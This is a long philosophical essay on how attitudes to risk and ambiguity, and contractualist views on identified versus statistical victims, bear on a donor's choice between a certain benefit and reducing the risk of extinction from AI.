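Alexander was right that people who care only about the living have reason to worry about a catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that they should be cautious. An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that actors who valued only their own survival should accept a higher risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also rejects one of the usual arguments for delay. It treats the replacement of humanity by AI as a terrible disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but denies that this must weigh as much as the loss of all future lives.

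The person-affecting stance does not favour work on present harms either. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths, launching it successfully one day sooner would save up to 170,000 people, more than the 1,000 that Programme A saves in the fund example or the 80,000 that Programme B saves in expectation. Someone who counts only people alive now and still chooses Programme A needs a further reason, perhaps that a certain benefit is better than a speculative one. Someone who wants a long pause also needs a further reason, such as a discount rate, a wish for humanity to survive, or the belief that nobody may risk other people's lives without asking them.

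## A donor's choice between a sure benefit and insurance against catastrophe

In the fund example, Programme A prevents 1,000 deaths for certain, while Programme B saves 80,000 lives in expectation but will probably save nobody. A donor may choose A out of caution, but some kinds of caution favour B. The philosopher Lara Buchak has shown that disliking bad outcomes and disliking unknown odds can lead to opposite choices between a sure benefit and protection against catastrophe.

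### Known and unknown odds

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known test of how people respond to unknown odds. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. A person bets on a colour, draws one ball from the urn of their choice and wins $100 if the colour is right. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022, *On the desire to make a difference*).

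No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify preferring the first urn for bets on both red and black. Preferring it for red suggests that someone thinks the second urn gives red less than a 50% chance, and preferring it for black suggests they think the same about black. But the two chances must add up to 100%. People with both preferences are avoiding the unknown odds themselves, which is called ambiguity aversion.

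Risk-avoidance is a separate attitude, because it concerns gambles whose odds are known. In an example from the essay *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a person can take two units of benefit for certain or toss a coin for five units or nothing. The toss is worth 2.5 units on average, but someone may still take the two units because they give the possibility of getting nothing more weight than its 50% probability. The essay treats both choices as rational.

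### Three programmes of equal expected value

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies both attitudes to a donor who wants only to do the most good. In her simplified world, the future turns out very badly (−100), neutrally (0) or very well (100). The donor can pay for one of three programmes:

- A steady-increase programme adds just over one unit of good if the future is neutral, which is by far the likeliest case. Buchak's real-life model is a charity that hands out mosquito nets.
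- Existential insurance lowers the chance of the very bad outcome by 0.01, as a campaign against nuclear weapons or for pandemic precautions might.
- An existential lottery raises the chance of the very good outcome by 0.01. Her examples include colonising Mars.

Each programme adds one unit in expectation, since 0.01 × 100 = 1, so a donor who goes by expected value has no reason to prefer one over another.

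Buchak represents risk-avoidance by treating a gamble as a series of steps up from its worst outcome. Her example is a day at the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The visitor is sure of at least 2, has a 0.8 chance of one unit more, and has a 0.4 chance of another three. The expected value is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. A risk-avoidant visitor gives the upper steps less weight than their probability. If the weights are the squares of the probabilities, 0.64 and 0.16, the day is worth 3.12.

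The same squared weights can be applied to the three programmes, assuming for illustration that the very bad and very good outcomes each start with a 5% chance. Insurance raises the chance of avoiding the very bad outcome from 95% to 96%, so the weight rises from 0.9025 to 0.9216. Avoiding that outcome is worth 100 units, so the gain is 1.91 units. The lottery raises the chance of the very good outcome from 5% to 6%, which adds only 0.11 units. The steady increase is still worth 1 unit.

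For ambiguity, Buchak uses a rule called α-maximin. The donor works out a programme's expected value under every probability that seems reasonable, keeps the lowest and the highest result, and combines them:

value = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value.

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes the donor's attitude to ambiguity. A donor with α below 0.5 is ambiguity-averse, and one with α = 0 considers only the lowest value.

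If the insurance could lower the chance of disaster by between 0.005 and 0.015, its expected gain is between 0.5 and 1.5. A donor with α = 0.25 then values it at 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75, and values the steady increase at 1. The same donor also values a lottery with an equally uncertain effect at 0.75.

| Programme | Expected gain | Gain to a risk-avoidant donor (squared weights) | Gain to an ambiguity-averse donor (α = 0.25) |
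|---|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.75 |
| Existential lottery | 1 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Risk-avoidance therefore favours insurance, and a taste for long shots favours the lottery. Ambiguity aversion favours the sure benefit and is the only attitude that can make it the best of the three. Buchak finds it surprising that no ordinary attitude to known risks can do this.

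Many people have both attitudes, and for them the result depends on which is stronger. With the squared weights and α = 0.25, the insurance in the table is worth about 1.43, still more than the sure benefit. If its effect could be anything from 0 to 0.02, its value falls to 0.96, slightly less than the sure benefit.

These rankings apply to programmes with equal expected values. When expected values differ, the two attitudes still raise or lower a programme's value, but a large enough difference in expected value can outweigh them.

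### Unknown odds in the fund example

Programme B saves 80 times as many lives as A in expectation, so a donor would need much stronger ambiguity aversion to prefer A. If B's effect could be anything from 0 to 2 in 100,000, it saves between 0 and 160,000 lives in expectation. Under α-maximin it is worth α × 160,000 lives, which is less than A's 1,000 only when α is below 1/160. A donor who puts 99% of the weight on the lowest value still values B at 1,600 lives and chooses it.

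If B lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 1,000,000, it saves at least 8,000 lives in expectation and is better than A at any α. So a donor can't defend A just by saying that B's effect is very uncertain. They must think B might lower the chance by less than 1 in 8 million, and give that possibility nearly all the weight.

A is easier to defend if B might do harm. Research meant to make AI safer could, for instance, help a developer build a dangerous system sooner. If B's effect ranges from raising the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 to lowering it by 3 in 100,000, the midpoint is the same as before, but the expected result now lies between 80,000 lives lost and 240,000 saved. At α = 0.25, the weighted loss and gain cancel out, so B's value is zero and A is the better choice.

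In the fund example, A's benefit is certain by assumption, but few real programmes offer that certainty. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, suspects that almost everything effective altruists support carries an important risk of backfiring. Greaves and colleagues add that the distant effects of health programmes are at least as hard to foresee as those of work to prevent extinction. A donor who counts only people alive now can ignore most of those distant effects, so A keeps much of its advantage in certainty for that donor.

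A fund that could divide its money might also hedge. Buchak imagines two charities that each do either one or two units of good for every $100. The donor doesn't know whether the first charity's chance of doing two units is 25% or 75%, but knows that the two charities' chances add up to 100%. The charities might be two research groups working from opposed theories. In expectation, giving $200 to one of them yields between 2.5 and 3.5 units, which is worth 2.75 at α = 0.25, while giving $100 to each yields exactly 3.

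This is a reason to support several approaches to AI safety that rely on conflicting assumptions. It doesn't favour splitting the money between A and B, because A's effect is already known, and knowing it doesn't help predict B's. The argument also depends on what other donors do. If nearly all of them back one of two such approaches, an ambiguity-averse donor may do better to give everything to the other.

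### The donor's own effect, or how the world turns out

So far, the calculations for the fund have been about what the donor achieves. A donor could instead be cautious about how the world turns out. In *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview, Greaves explained that caution about one's own impact and caution about the outcome lead to opposite conclusions about whether to work on preventing extinction. Donors who want to be sure of having made a difference should avoid this work, because the chance that their contribution decides the outcome is tiny. Donors who want above all to avoid a terrible future have more reason to do it than someone who goes by expected value.

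The same split arises when the odds are unknown. Suppose the chance that everyone dies is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and Programme B would reduce that chance by one ten-thousandth of its value. If the chance is 1%, B lowers it by 1 in 1,000,000 and saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If it is 20%, B lowers it by 20 in 1,000,000 and saves 160,000.

Suppose two donors are both as ambiguity-averse as possible (α = 0). The first cares about how many lives her own money saves. Her worst case is the 1% danger, in which there is little for B to prevent, so she values B at 8,000 lives. The second cares about how many people survive. His worst case is the 20% danger, in which 1.6 billion people die in expectation, so he values B at the 160,000 lives it saves in that case. The second donor therefore values B twenty times as highly as the first, even though they have the same evidence and the same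 α.

Both donors would still choose B over the 1,000 lives A would save. If B removed only one millionth of the danger, the figures would be 80 for the first donor and 1,600 for the second, so the first would switch to A and the second would stay with B.

The gap is even wider for risk-avoidance. With the original figures and squared weights, a donor who is cautious about her own effect multiplies 8 billion lives by the square of 1 in 100,000, so she values B at 0.8 of a life. A donor who is cautious about the world and starts from a 5% chance of extinction values B at about 152,000 lives.

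That second figure depends on extinction being the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a worse one, a billion years in which most people live in unremitting pain. In his model, a long happy future is a hundred times more likely than this long miserable one, so preventing extinction does great good in expectation. But it also makes the miserable future slightly more likely, and a sufficiently risk-avoidant donor gives that worst case so much weight that hastening extinction ranks as the best option. Pettigrew expects many readers to reject the assumptions behind this conclusion, and takes no side himself.

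Nearly all the suffering in Pettigrew's example falls on people not yet born, so it hardly matters to a donor who counts only people alive now. A smaller version of the problem remains if advanced AI could leave living people in a condition they would consider worse than death. A risk-avoidant donor would then need to know whether Programme B makes that outcome more likely.

### Objections to caution about one's own difference

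Greaves and colleagues argue that benevolence is a wish for the world to go better, and that caution about one's own contribution can conflict with it. They imagine a rescuer, Jon, who hears of a landslide. If it is severe, his help will save six people and fourteen will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would then save more people. His hope does no harm, since he can't affect the landslide, but it isn't benevolent.

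Their first main argument concerns choices that do affect the world. A fair coin decides how much good there will be after each of three actions (the 21 stands for any number slightly above 20):

| Action | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| First option | 20 | 10 |
| Second option | 10 | 21 |

The first option leads to 10 or 20 units of good with equal chances, and the second to 10 or 21. The second is at least as likely to reach any given level of good, and more likely to reach 21. It therefore stochastically dominates the first, and anyone who cares only about the world should choose it. But compared with doing nothing, the first option adds 10 units whichever way the coin lands, while the second adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who is cautious enough about their own contribution therefore picks the first option, even though it is worse for the world.

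This argument works against risk aversion about one's own effect but not against ambiguity aversion. As Greaves and colleagues acknowledge, a donor can dislike unknown odds in their own contribution and still respect stochastic dominance.

Their second argument, which they call collective defeat, applies to both attitudes. Two donors each bet on one of Ellsberg's urns, one on black and the other on red. If they choose the same urn, both bets depend on the same ball. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn and 11 with the unknown urn, where the chance of either colour is between 40% and 60%. Alone, each donor expects to save 5 lives with the known urn and between 4.4 and 6.6 with the unknown one. At α = 0.25, the donors value the unknown urn at 4.95, so both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them must win, so together they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they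 would have been certain to save 11.

One reply is that the two donors should be cautious about what they achieve together. Greaves and colleagues accept that this would solve the problem for those two, but ask why the group should include only them. If it included everybody, caution about what the group achieves would be hard to distinguish from concern for the world as a whole.

Buchak also treats the choice between individual and collective giving as an open question, and the answer matters a great deal for extinction. Suppose 10,000 funds each face the choice between A and B, and their effects add up. If every fund chose B, the chance of extinction would fall by ten percentage points. Applying the squared weights to this combined effect makes it worth 80 million lives, compared with 10 million if every fund chose A. But a fund that applied the same weights to its own effect alone would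 value B at less than one life and choose A.

A second reply is that people may reasonably want to have achieved something with their lives. Someone who gives up a comfortable income to work on preventing extinction, and whose work makes no difference, might feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues answer that this reply isn't coherent for people who hoped to find meaning by being benevolent, since they would be giving up benevolence to get meaning. But that doesn't refute a donor who openly wants both a better world and a personal part in improving it. This defence is harder for a government or a large foundation to use, because its spending isn't meant to give meaning to an official's life.

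St Jules, who has some sympathy with this kind of caution, tries to repair it. In the coin example, one could compare each option's worst result with the worst result of doing nothing, and its best result with the best, regardless of which side of the coin produces them. This method again selects the better option, but he admits that it loses part of the original idea, which was to ask what one's action changes in each possible situation.

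He also objects to comparing every option with doing nothing. Almost any action might indirectly cause a disaster, and might equally prevent one, so a donor who gives extra weight to the harm they might cause could end up never acting. Some of his proposed fixes no longer treat doing nothing as special, but they can then favour long shots even more strongly than expected value does, so they would not help the case for Programme A.

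### Whether disliking unknown odds is reasonable

According to *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian, 2019), decision theorists disagree about whether a rational person may be ambiguity-averse. The moral question is separate, because a donor or doctor risks other people's lives. Jabarian examines a theory by Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve, who argue that exposing someone to unknown odds is itself a burden on them. In his example, Ann will go blind unless she is treated. One treatment is known to work half the time, while the other is new and its chance of working is unknown. On Rowe and Voorhoeve's view, the new treatment makes Ann's prospects worse even though the possible results are the same, so her doctor should choose the familiar one.

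Jabarian replies with a variation on the urns. A patient recovers if two balls drawn from the same urn have the same colour, with the first put back before the second draw. The chance of a match is 50% with the known urn and p² + (1 − p)² with the unknown urn, where p is the share of red balls. The chance with the unknown urn is 58% if p is 70%, and it never falls below 50%. A doctor who avoids the unknown urn at each draw therefore gives up a better chance of recovery, or at best gains nothing.

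Jabarian's example shows that avoiding unknown odds one step at a time is a mistake, but it is less damaging to someone who evaluates the whole plan. Under α-maximin, two draws from the unknown urn have a lowest chance of 50% and a highest chance of 100%, so they beat two draws from the known urn at any α above zero. An ambiguity-averse donor can accept the example if they judge a programme by its overall effect rather than by how many uncertain steps it involves.

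It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak lists three candidates: the giver's attitude, that of the people the gift affects, and a single attitude that morality requires of everyone. Jabarian doubts that a planner may impose caution on people who would rather take the chance. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) disputes the argument that respect for others requires a chooser to follow those people's attitude to risk where it is known and to be risk-avoidant where it isn't. His objections concern choices on behalf of future generations, whom nobody can consult.

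When the possible victims are alive, a donor can ask them, but the answers may not settle much. Buchak expects that giving weight to people's actual attitudes would usually lead to risk-avoidance, ambiguity aversion or both. These favour opposite choices about existential insurance, so a survey would have to measure how strong each is. It would also have to ask what people are cautious about. Few of the 8 billion people Programme B protects would care whether this particular fund had made the difference, which is a good reason for a fund acting on their behalf to judge by how the world turns out.

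### Unknown dangers and unknown remedies

Climate change is a familiar case in which unknown odds support prevention. Buchak notes that if three plausible climate models gave different probabilities for a drastic rise in sea level, scientists would generally report the range or all three figures rather than simply average them. If the probabilities were, say, 5%, 10% and 30%, a measure that removes a tenth of the danger would lower it by 1.5 percentage points on average. A government that is cautious about how the world turns out would plan for the 30% model, where the measure lowers the danger by 3 points. A government that dislikes ambiguity more should be willing to pay more for the measure.

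This is one way to make sense of the precautionary principle, which in its usual form holds that people should act against a serious threat without waiting for proof of it. The climate argument works because it assumes that the size of the danger is uncertain but that the measure removes a known share of it. In AI safety, the effect of the remedy is often uncertain too. Greaves and colleagues point out that experiments can show what a well-chosen health programme does, whereas estimates of what work against extinction from advanced AI achieves are largely guesswork.

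Suppose Programme B might remove anywhere from none of the danger to two ten-thousandths of it. A maximally ambiguity-averse donor judges each programme by its worst case, which here is a 20% danger that Programme B does nothing to reduce. Such a donor gives Programme B no credit, even if they care only about how the world turns out. They choose Programme A, although they take the danger as seriously as before.

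People in the AI debate draw opposite conclusions from unknown odds partly because they apply the uncertainty to different things. Big Technology treats the lack of a reliable figure as a reason to dismiss alarming estimates. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 study put the burden of proof on those who expect humans to be safe, so they treat ignorance about the danger as a reason to act against it. AlgorithmWatch's objection to arguments from tiny probabilities is different, because a probability can be tiny without being unknown.

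A donor who is cautious about how the world turns out should pay more attention to a danger whose upper limit nobody can establish. But the same caution applies to measures against the danger. The odds of a pause going wrong in the ways Bostrom suggests are also unknown, so disliking ambiguity doesn't by itself favour a pause.

Better evidence about remedies would therefore do more to change an ambiguity-averse donor's mind than a more precise estimate of the danger. In the fund example, good evidence that B lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 1,000,000 would be enough, even if nobody knew whether the danger was 1% or 20%.

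## Saving known victims or lowering everyone's risk

A donor might accept every figure in the fund example, have no special dislike of unknown odds, and still choose Programme A because they could not justify Programme B to the 1,000 people it leaves to die. Each of those people would lose their life, while anyone else's strongest objection to Programme A is that it leaves them with an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Some moral philosophers think such comparisons between individuals decide what is right. Whether the comparison favours Programme A depends on whether anyone knows who the 1,000 people are.

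### Justifying a choice to each person

Contractualism is the theory that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, individually. In the best-known version, which T. M. Scanlon published in 1998, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only to the burdens a principle would place on them personally. Whether an objection is reasonable depends on the burdens the alternatives would place on others.

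In Scanlon's main example, a technician named Jones is trapped against exposed wires during the World Cup final. The wires give him very painful shocks, and the only way to free him is to cut the broadcast for several minutes, which would make millions of viewers miss part of the match. If their annoyance adds up, enough viewers will outweigh Jones. Scanlon rejects adding up many people's claims in this way, which is called aggregation. He compares Jones with each viewer separately, finds that no viewer has nearly as much to lose, and concludes that one should free Jones however many people are watching. One common reason for this view is that nobody experiences the sum of a million annoyances.

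A complete ban on aggregation also has odd results. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that it would stop us from preferring to spare a million people one broken leg each rather than spare one person two broken legs. Many philosophers therefore accept partial aggregation, which adds claims together but counts only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim against them. Many lost limbs can then outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Scanlon himself thinks one should save two strangers rather than one. He argues that if the rescuer saved the one, the additional stranger could complain that their presence had made no difference.

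### Two ways to measure a claim under risk

Jones is certainly in pain, but people at risk from AI may never be harmed. Contractualists measure the claims of such people in two ways. An ex ante claim belongs to a particular person and depends on their prospects before the outcome is known, so a one-in-five chance of being saved from death gives a fifth of a full claim. An ex post claim belongs to whoever ends up being harmed, even if nobody yet knows who that is.

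Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, retells a case in which ex ante and ex post views lead to different conclusions. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five available doses of a medicine. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, each of the five has a claim only a fifth as strong as Bernard's, so Bernard should get the medicine. Ex post, one person dies whoever gets the medicine, so the two sides have equal claims.

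The ex post measure seems to give due weight to the fact that a real person will die. But suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, but it will kill about 100 of them, and ex post their complaints seem strong enough to forbid it. This is one of the main reasons contractualists give for measuring claims ex ante.

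### Bed nets or existential-risk work

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* uses the ex ante measure to argue that donors should help the world's poorest people before they try to prevent extinction. The philosopher Bob Fischer wrote it with an anonymous co-author. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

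1. Contractualists should save a few people from a grave harm they would otherwise certainly suffer, rather than save far more people from comparatively tiny harms.
2. The same holds for chances, so a large cut in a few people's risk of death comes before tiny cuts in the risk of far more people.
3. A donation to AMF lowers some people's risk of death by much more than work against extinction lowers anyone's.
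4. So, other things being equal, a donor who gives to one of the two should give to AMF.

The example of Jones supports the first premise. The second depends on the ex ante measure, which the essay illustrates with an example. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives on average and helping Amy saves half a life, but Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as any other, so she takes priority. The argument doesn't require always helping whoever faces the greatest risk. Rethink Priorities allows that one might save 1,000 people who each face a 49% risk rather than one person who faces a 50% risk.

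Two considerations support the third premise. First, any particular future person is extremely unlikely to be born, since that depends on which sperm meets which egg, so they have almost no ex ante claim. Second, work against extinction probably changes the risk of it very little. The essay mentions a common assumption of one basis point, or 1 in 10,000.

Short timelines remove the first of these considerations, because the potential victims already exist. The essay concedes that if extinction from AI is likely enough, and donors can reduce the danger enough, preventing it "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism", though its authors doubt that most people see the odds this way.

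The third premise has a further weakness. The essay admits that donors rarely give nets to children they can identify, and that a donation is more like choosing recipients at random across a region. Suppose, for illustration, that a donation buys 1,000 nets and each lowers its user's chance of dying by 1 in 500, so that the nets save two lives on average whoever receives them. If the donor knows who will get the nets, each recipient has a claim of 1 in 500. If a million people are equally likely to get one, each has a claim of only 1 in 500,000. A programme that lowered everyone's risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would lose to the nets by a factor of 20 in the first case and beat them by a factor of 50 in the second.

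### The fund example with and without names

Programme A prevents 1,000 deaths among 100 million users of a service. The example does not specify whether anyone knows which users would die.

| What the fund knows about Programme A | Strongest claim under A | Each person's claim under B |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 people are known | Nearly 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| They could be any of the 100 million users | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

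If we know who the 1,000 are, each of them has a claim about 100,000 times as strong as anyone's claim under Programme B, and an ex ante contractualist chooses A. If we don't, each user gains exactly as much from either programme, so A's advantage disappears. The other 7.9 billion people gain only from B. By Scanlon's reasoning about the additional stranger, they could complain if the fund acted as though they weren't there, so the contractualist now has a reason to choose B, even though A saves the same number of people in both cases.

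The date of the harm does not affect the strength of a person's claim. Suppose a faulty medical AI has given 1,000 known patients a treatment that will kill them in ten years unless somebody acts now. Each patient has a claim of nearly 1, even if a catastrophe could come in five years. Now suppose the fault will instead kill 1,000 unknown users out of 100 million next week. Each user has a claim of 1 in 100,000, although the harm is about to happen.

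An identified victim is someone known in advance to be the one who will be harmed. Programme B has no identified victims, because the catastrophe it guards against will probably not happen. One could in principle list everybody who would die if humanity became extinct, but being named on that list would not make someone an identified victim.

Ex ante contractualism therefore supports the harm-focused view less than it first appears to. It favours treating a patient whom an AI system has already injured, and who may also have a claim to redress. But a rule that makes hiring software fairer mostly protects future applicants whom nobody can yet identify, and each applicant's claim may be small.

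Without any aggregation, the ex ante view is also hard to believe when the risk to everyone is large. Suppose a programme could remove a 50% chance that everyone dies. Each person's claim would be half as strong as that of a single known person facing certain death, so the view implies that saving the one person comes first. Partial aggregation avoids this, but its defenders must then decide how small a chance of death can be and still count.

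### Two missiles

Suppose two missiles are falling and there is time to destroy only one. One is certain to kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The other is certain to kill 1,000 people in large cities, but nobody can tell which 1,000. If a billion people live in those cities, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. Bob's ex ante claim is a million times as strong as any one resident's, so an ex ante contractualist destroys the missile aimed at Bob and lets the 1,000 die.

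Almost everyone would choose the other missile. Their reason can't be a preference for long shots, since the number of deaths is certain in both cases. The example is also a problem for people who prioritise present harms, because the 1,000 could just as well be the unknown users whom Programme A would save. On the ex ante view, saving one known victim would take priority over saving all of them.

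Francis makes the same objection with a more extreme case. A quintillion people must enter a lottery that will kill a trillion of them, and we can either stop the lottery or save a man called Ted from losing a hand. Each entrant has a one-in-a-million chance of death, which seems too small to count beside the certain loss of a hand, so the ex ante view apparently favours saving Ted's hand.

Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, replies that individual claims are only one part of morality, and that people also have reasons to promote well-being, which can favour saving the greater number. Francis answers that Frick would still have to explain why we may add up well-being when weighing 800 lives against one, but not when weighing headaches against a death. If he could explain that, he would already have a theory of when to aggregate, and individual claims would seem to add nothing to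 it.

Rethink Priorities makes a weaker claim for contractualism. Its essay addresses people who may prefer other moral theories but give contractualism some credence. Its argument may give them a reason to spend part of a budget on bed nets, but it doesn't show that they should stop working to prevent extinction.

### Victims whose fate is already fixed

Another contractualist reply is that some unknown victims have full claims. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case in which a government has two ways to stop a comet carrying a deadly pathogen. One releases a hazard over Florida that will cause Bob Johnson to lose a leg. The other releases dust over 40 million Californians, exactly one of whom will die because of a genetic predisposition.

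Steuwer argues that the government should not release the dust over California to spare Bob's leg. Releasing it would be right if each Californian had only a 1-in-40-million claim, but one particular person has the predisposition and is certain to die if the dust is released. Steuwer holds that this person has a full claim, which outweighs Bob's, even though the government doesn't know who they are.

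Steuwer then replaces the dust with a giant roulette wheel that will kill one Californian truly at random. Before the wheel spins, no one is certain to die, so nobody has a full claim. He accepts that the government may now choose California and save Bob's leg. He calls his view objective ex ante contractualism because it relies on the real chances people face, not on what a decision-maker knows.

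This view helps with some versions of the two-missile case. If a computer has already chosen the 1,000 targets, each of those people has a full claim, and together they outnumber Bob. If the missile will select its victims at random, Bob still comes first. The same distinction applies to Programme A. Suppose the 1,000 users who will die all have a rare allergy to a drug that a medical AI recommends. They have full claims even though no one could list them, so A regains its advantage over B.

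The view is harder to apply to Programme B. Facts that nobody knows may already determine whether current methods will produce a dangerous AI. If so, the real chance that B saves everyone might be close to 0 or close to 1, and a donor would have to rely on an estimate.

Francis reports two arguments that Steuwer gives for accepting his verdict in random cases. Steuwer first argues that preferring many statistical lives to fewer identified ones, together with other plausible claims, leads to circular preferences. Francis replies that partial aggregation already has this problem when there is no risk. Steuwer also argues that describing a lottery as a choice that leaves 800 people dead already assumes the ex post view, when one could instead describe it as leaving eight million people with a small chance of death. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, and that the 800 deaths matter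 whichever one we prefer.

### A small risk to very many people

Francis's main case is close to the fund example. One hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will be killed. A rescuer can either save the Texans or remove the risk to New York, which would save 800 people on average. The usual ex ante and ex post views both favour saving the Texans, but Francis favours removing the risk to New York.

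The argument starts from a lottery that is certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers. If we should stop that lottery rather than save a single known person, then a 1-in-10,000 risk of death must count even against a certain death. Now suppose the New Yorkers will either all die or all survive, but each still faces a 1-in-10,000 risk. Francis holds that the strength of a person's claim, and whether it counts at all, can't depend on how many other people's claims could be satisfied along with it. So the New Yorkers' claims still count, and together they outweigh the Texans'.

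Contractualists will find that principle hard to give up, because it also explains why the football viewers can't combine their annoyance into one large complaint against Jones.

However, if every small risk of death carried as much weight as a certain death, it would be wrong to drive to a pharmacy for aspirin, since the car might kill a pedestrian. Francis therefore distinguishes whether a claim stays in the comparison from how strongly it can exclude other claims. A small risk of death stays in because death is at stake, but it can exclude lesser claims only in proportion to its probability, so the pedestrian's tiny risk doesn't rule out the drive.

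On this view Programme B wins the fund example by 80,000 lives to 1,000, whether or not anyone knows who A would save.

The view has the uncomfortable implication that preventing a migraine for everyone in Texas could take priority over saving one Californian, to be chosen at random, from being killed. Each Californian's risk of death is too small to rule out weighing the migraines against it, and enough migraines outweigh the death. Francis accepts this and compares it with in-flight entertainment. Air pollution kills about 3.3 million people a year, and if pollution is proportional to spending, making in-flight entertainment systems causes roughly 100 to 330 of those deaths. Few people think airlines must remove the screens. The example shows that people tolerate statistical deaths for small pleasures, but they may do so only because they have never thought about those deaths.

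### When everyone dies or nobody does

Curran argues that the ex post view also usually fails to justify work against catastrophe, even though it counts the people who would die whoever they are. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can save ten patients from near-certain death or pay for AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country, which saves 50 lives on average.

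If each person's risk were independent, about 50 people would actually be saved, and ex post there would be about 50 complaints of death against ten. But a catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. That leaves 100 million complaints, each discounted by 99.99995%, against ten that are nearly undiscounted. Compared one by one, the patients' complaints are far stronger. Arthur also can't tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 others, because he is almost certain that saving them would have led to no other deaths.

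Curran thinks partial aggregation doesn't change the result. She asks whether someone may protect their own interest at another's expense. In one example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross, and Curran concludes that tiny risks of death don't count when weighed against a nearly certain death.

The example is less convincing when many people share the risk. If Harry's crossing the road had a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth, few people would want him to cross, though each person's risk would be tiny. That supports Francis's view that the claims should count.

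Curran finds it plausible that morality should permit work on catastrophic risks, so she is not simply defending the choice to save the patients. She suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently permit such work while protecting people like Jones.

### Which parts hold for people alive now

Curran argues against longtermism, while Arthur's choice concerns people already alive. But Curran writes that the claims' weakness does not come from their "future-ness", and the all-or-nothing structure is the same whether extinction comes in five years or a thousand. Under Programme B, 8 billion people each have a complaint of death, discounted by 99.999%.

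Her explanation of why the claims are so weak is less secure for contemporaries. She attributes it to how little control anyone has over the far future, and people may have more control over the next few years. The most that any programme can do for a person is remove the whole risk they face. On the concerned forecasters' median in the 2023 study, 20%, that gives each person a claim of at most 0.2. On the sceptics' 0.12%, it is at most about 1 in 800. (Both forecasts run to 2100, so some of the victims would not be contemporaries.)

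Harry could probably refuse to cross if he had a one-in-five chance of being killed. By Curran's own test, a claim based on that level of risk might therefore count against a certain death, and 8 billion such claims would be overwhelming. A claim based on a 1-in-800 risk is a harder case. The forecasts change how much a programme is worth to someone who simply adds up expected lives, but for a partial aggregationist they may also determine whether its beneficiaries' claims count at all.

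In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers an objection that concerns only people alive now. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing the ten million people in a city. A government can either protect the city or pay to treat one patient, Donald, who will otherwise die. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives on average, but her argument seems to require the government to treat Donald.

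One of Curran's replies is to judge whole programmes of prevention. A single flood barrier may never be needed, but a country that builds many can be almost sure of saving someone. She admits that this leaves out programmes with, say, a 70% chance of saving lives, unless one accepts partial aggregation. Judging whole programmes could also justify a useless project that happened to belong to a successful one.

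This reply doesn't fit extinction well, because humanity can die out only once, whereas a country can suffer many floods. Ten thousand measures like Programme B might together lower the risk by ten percentage points. Each person's claim to the whole set would then be 0.1, much stronger than their claim to any one measure, but there would still be a 90% chance that the set had made no difference.

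Her other reply is that it matters why the odds are low. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, so they are more likely to be useful over a longer period. Efforts to shape the far future have low odds because they may not work at all. Among measures against AI catastrophe, a well-tested way of shutting down a dangerous system would resemble the buildings, while speculative research would be closer to the far-future efforts.

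### Certainty that a victim exists

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) defends priority for identified victims with a case in which it is uncertain whether one of two acts endangers anyone. Someone must either fire a revolver once at a person, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Both acts have the same chance of killing a person, but Zameska argues that one should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification to actual people. If the box is empty, firing the gun would endanger a real person for the sake of nobody.

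Zameska suggests that this often justifies giving priority to identified victims, because we know they exist, while statistical victims may not. But the view seems to require destroying a box that might hold 100 people rather than exposing one person to the gun. Zameska grants that this looks extremely implausible, though he blames contractualism's general resistance to aggregation.

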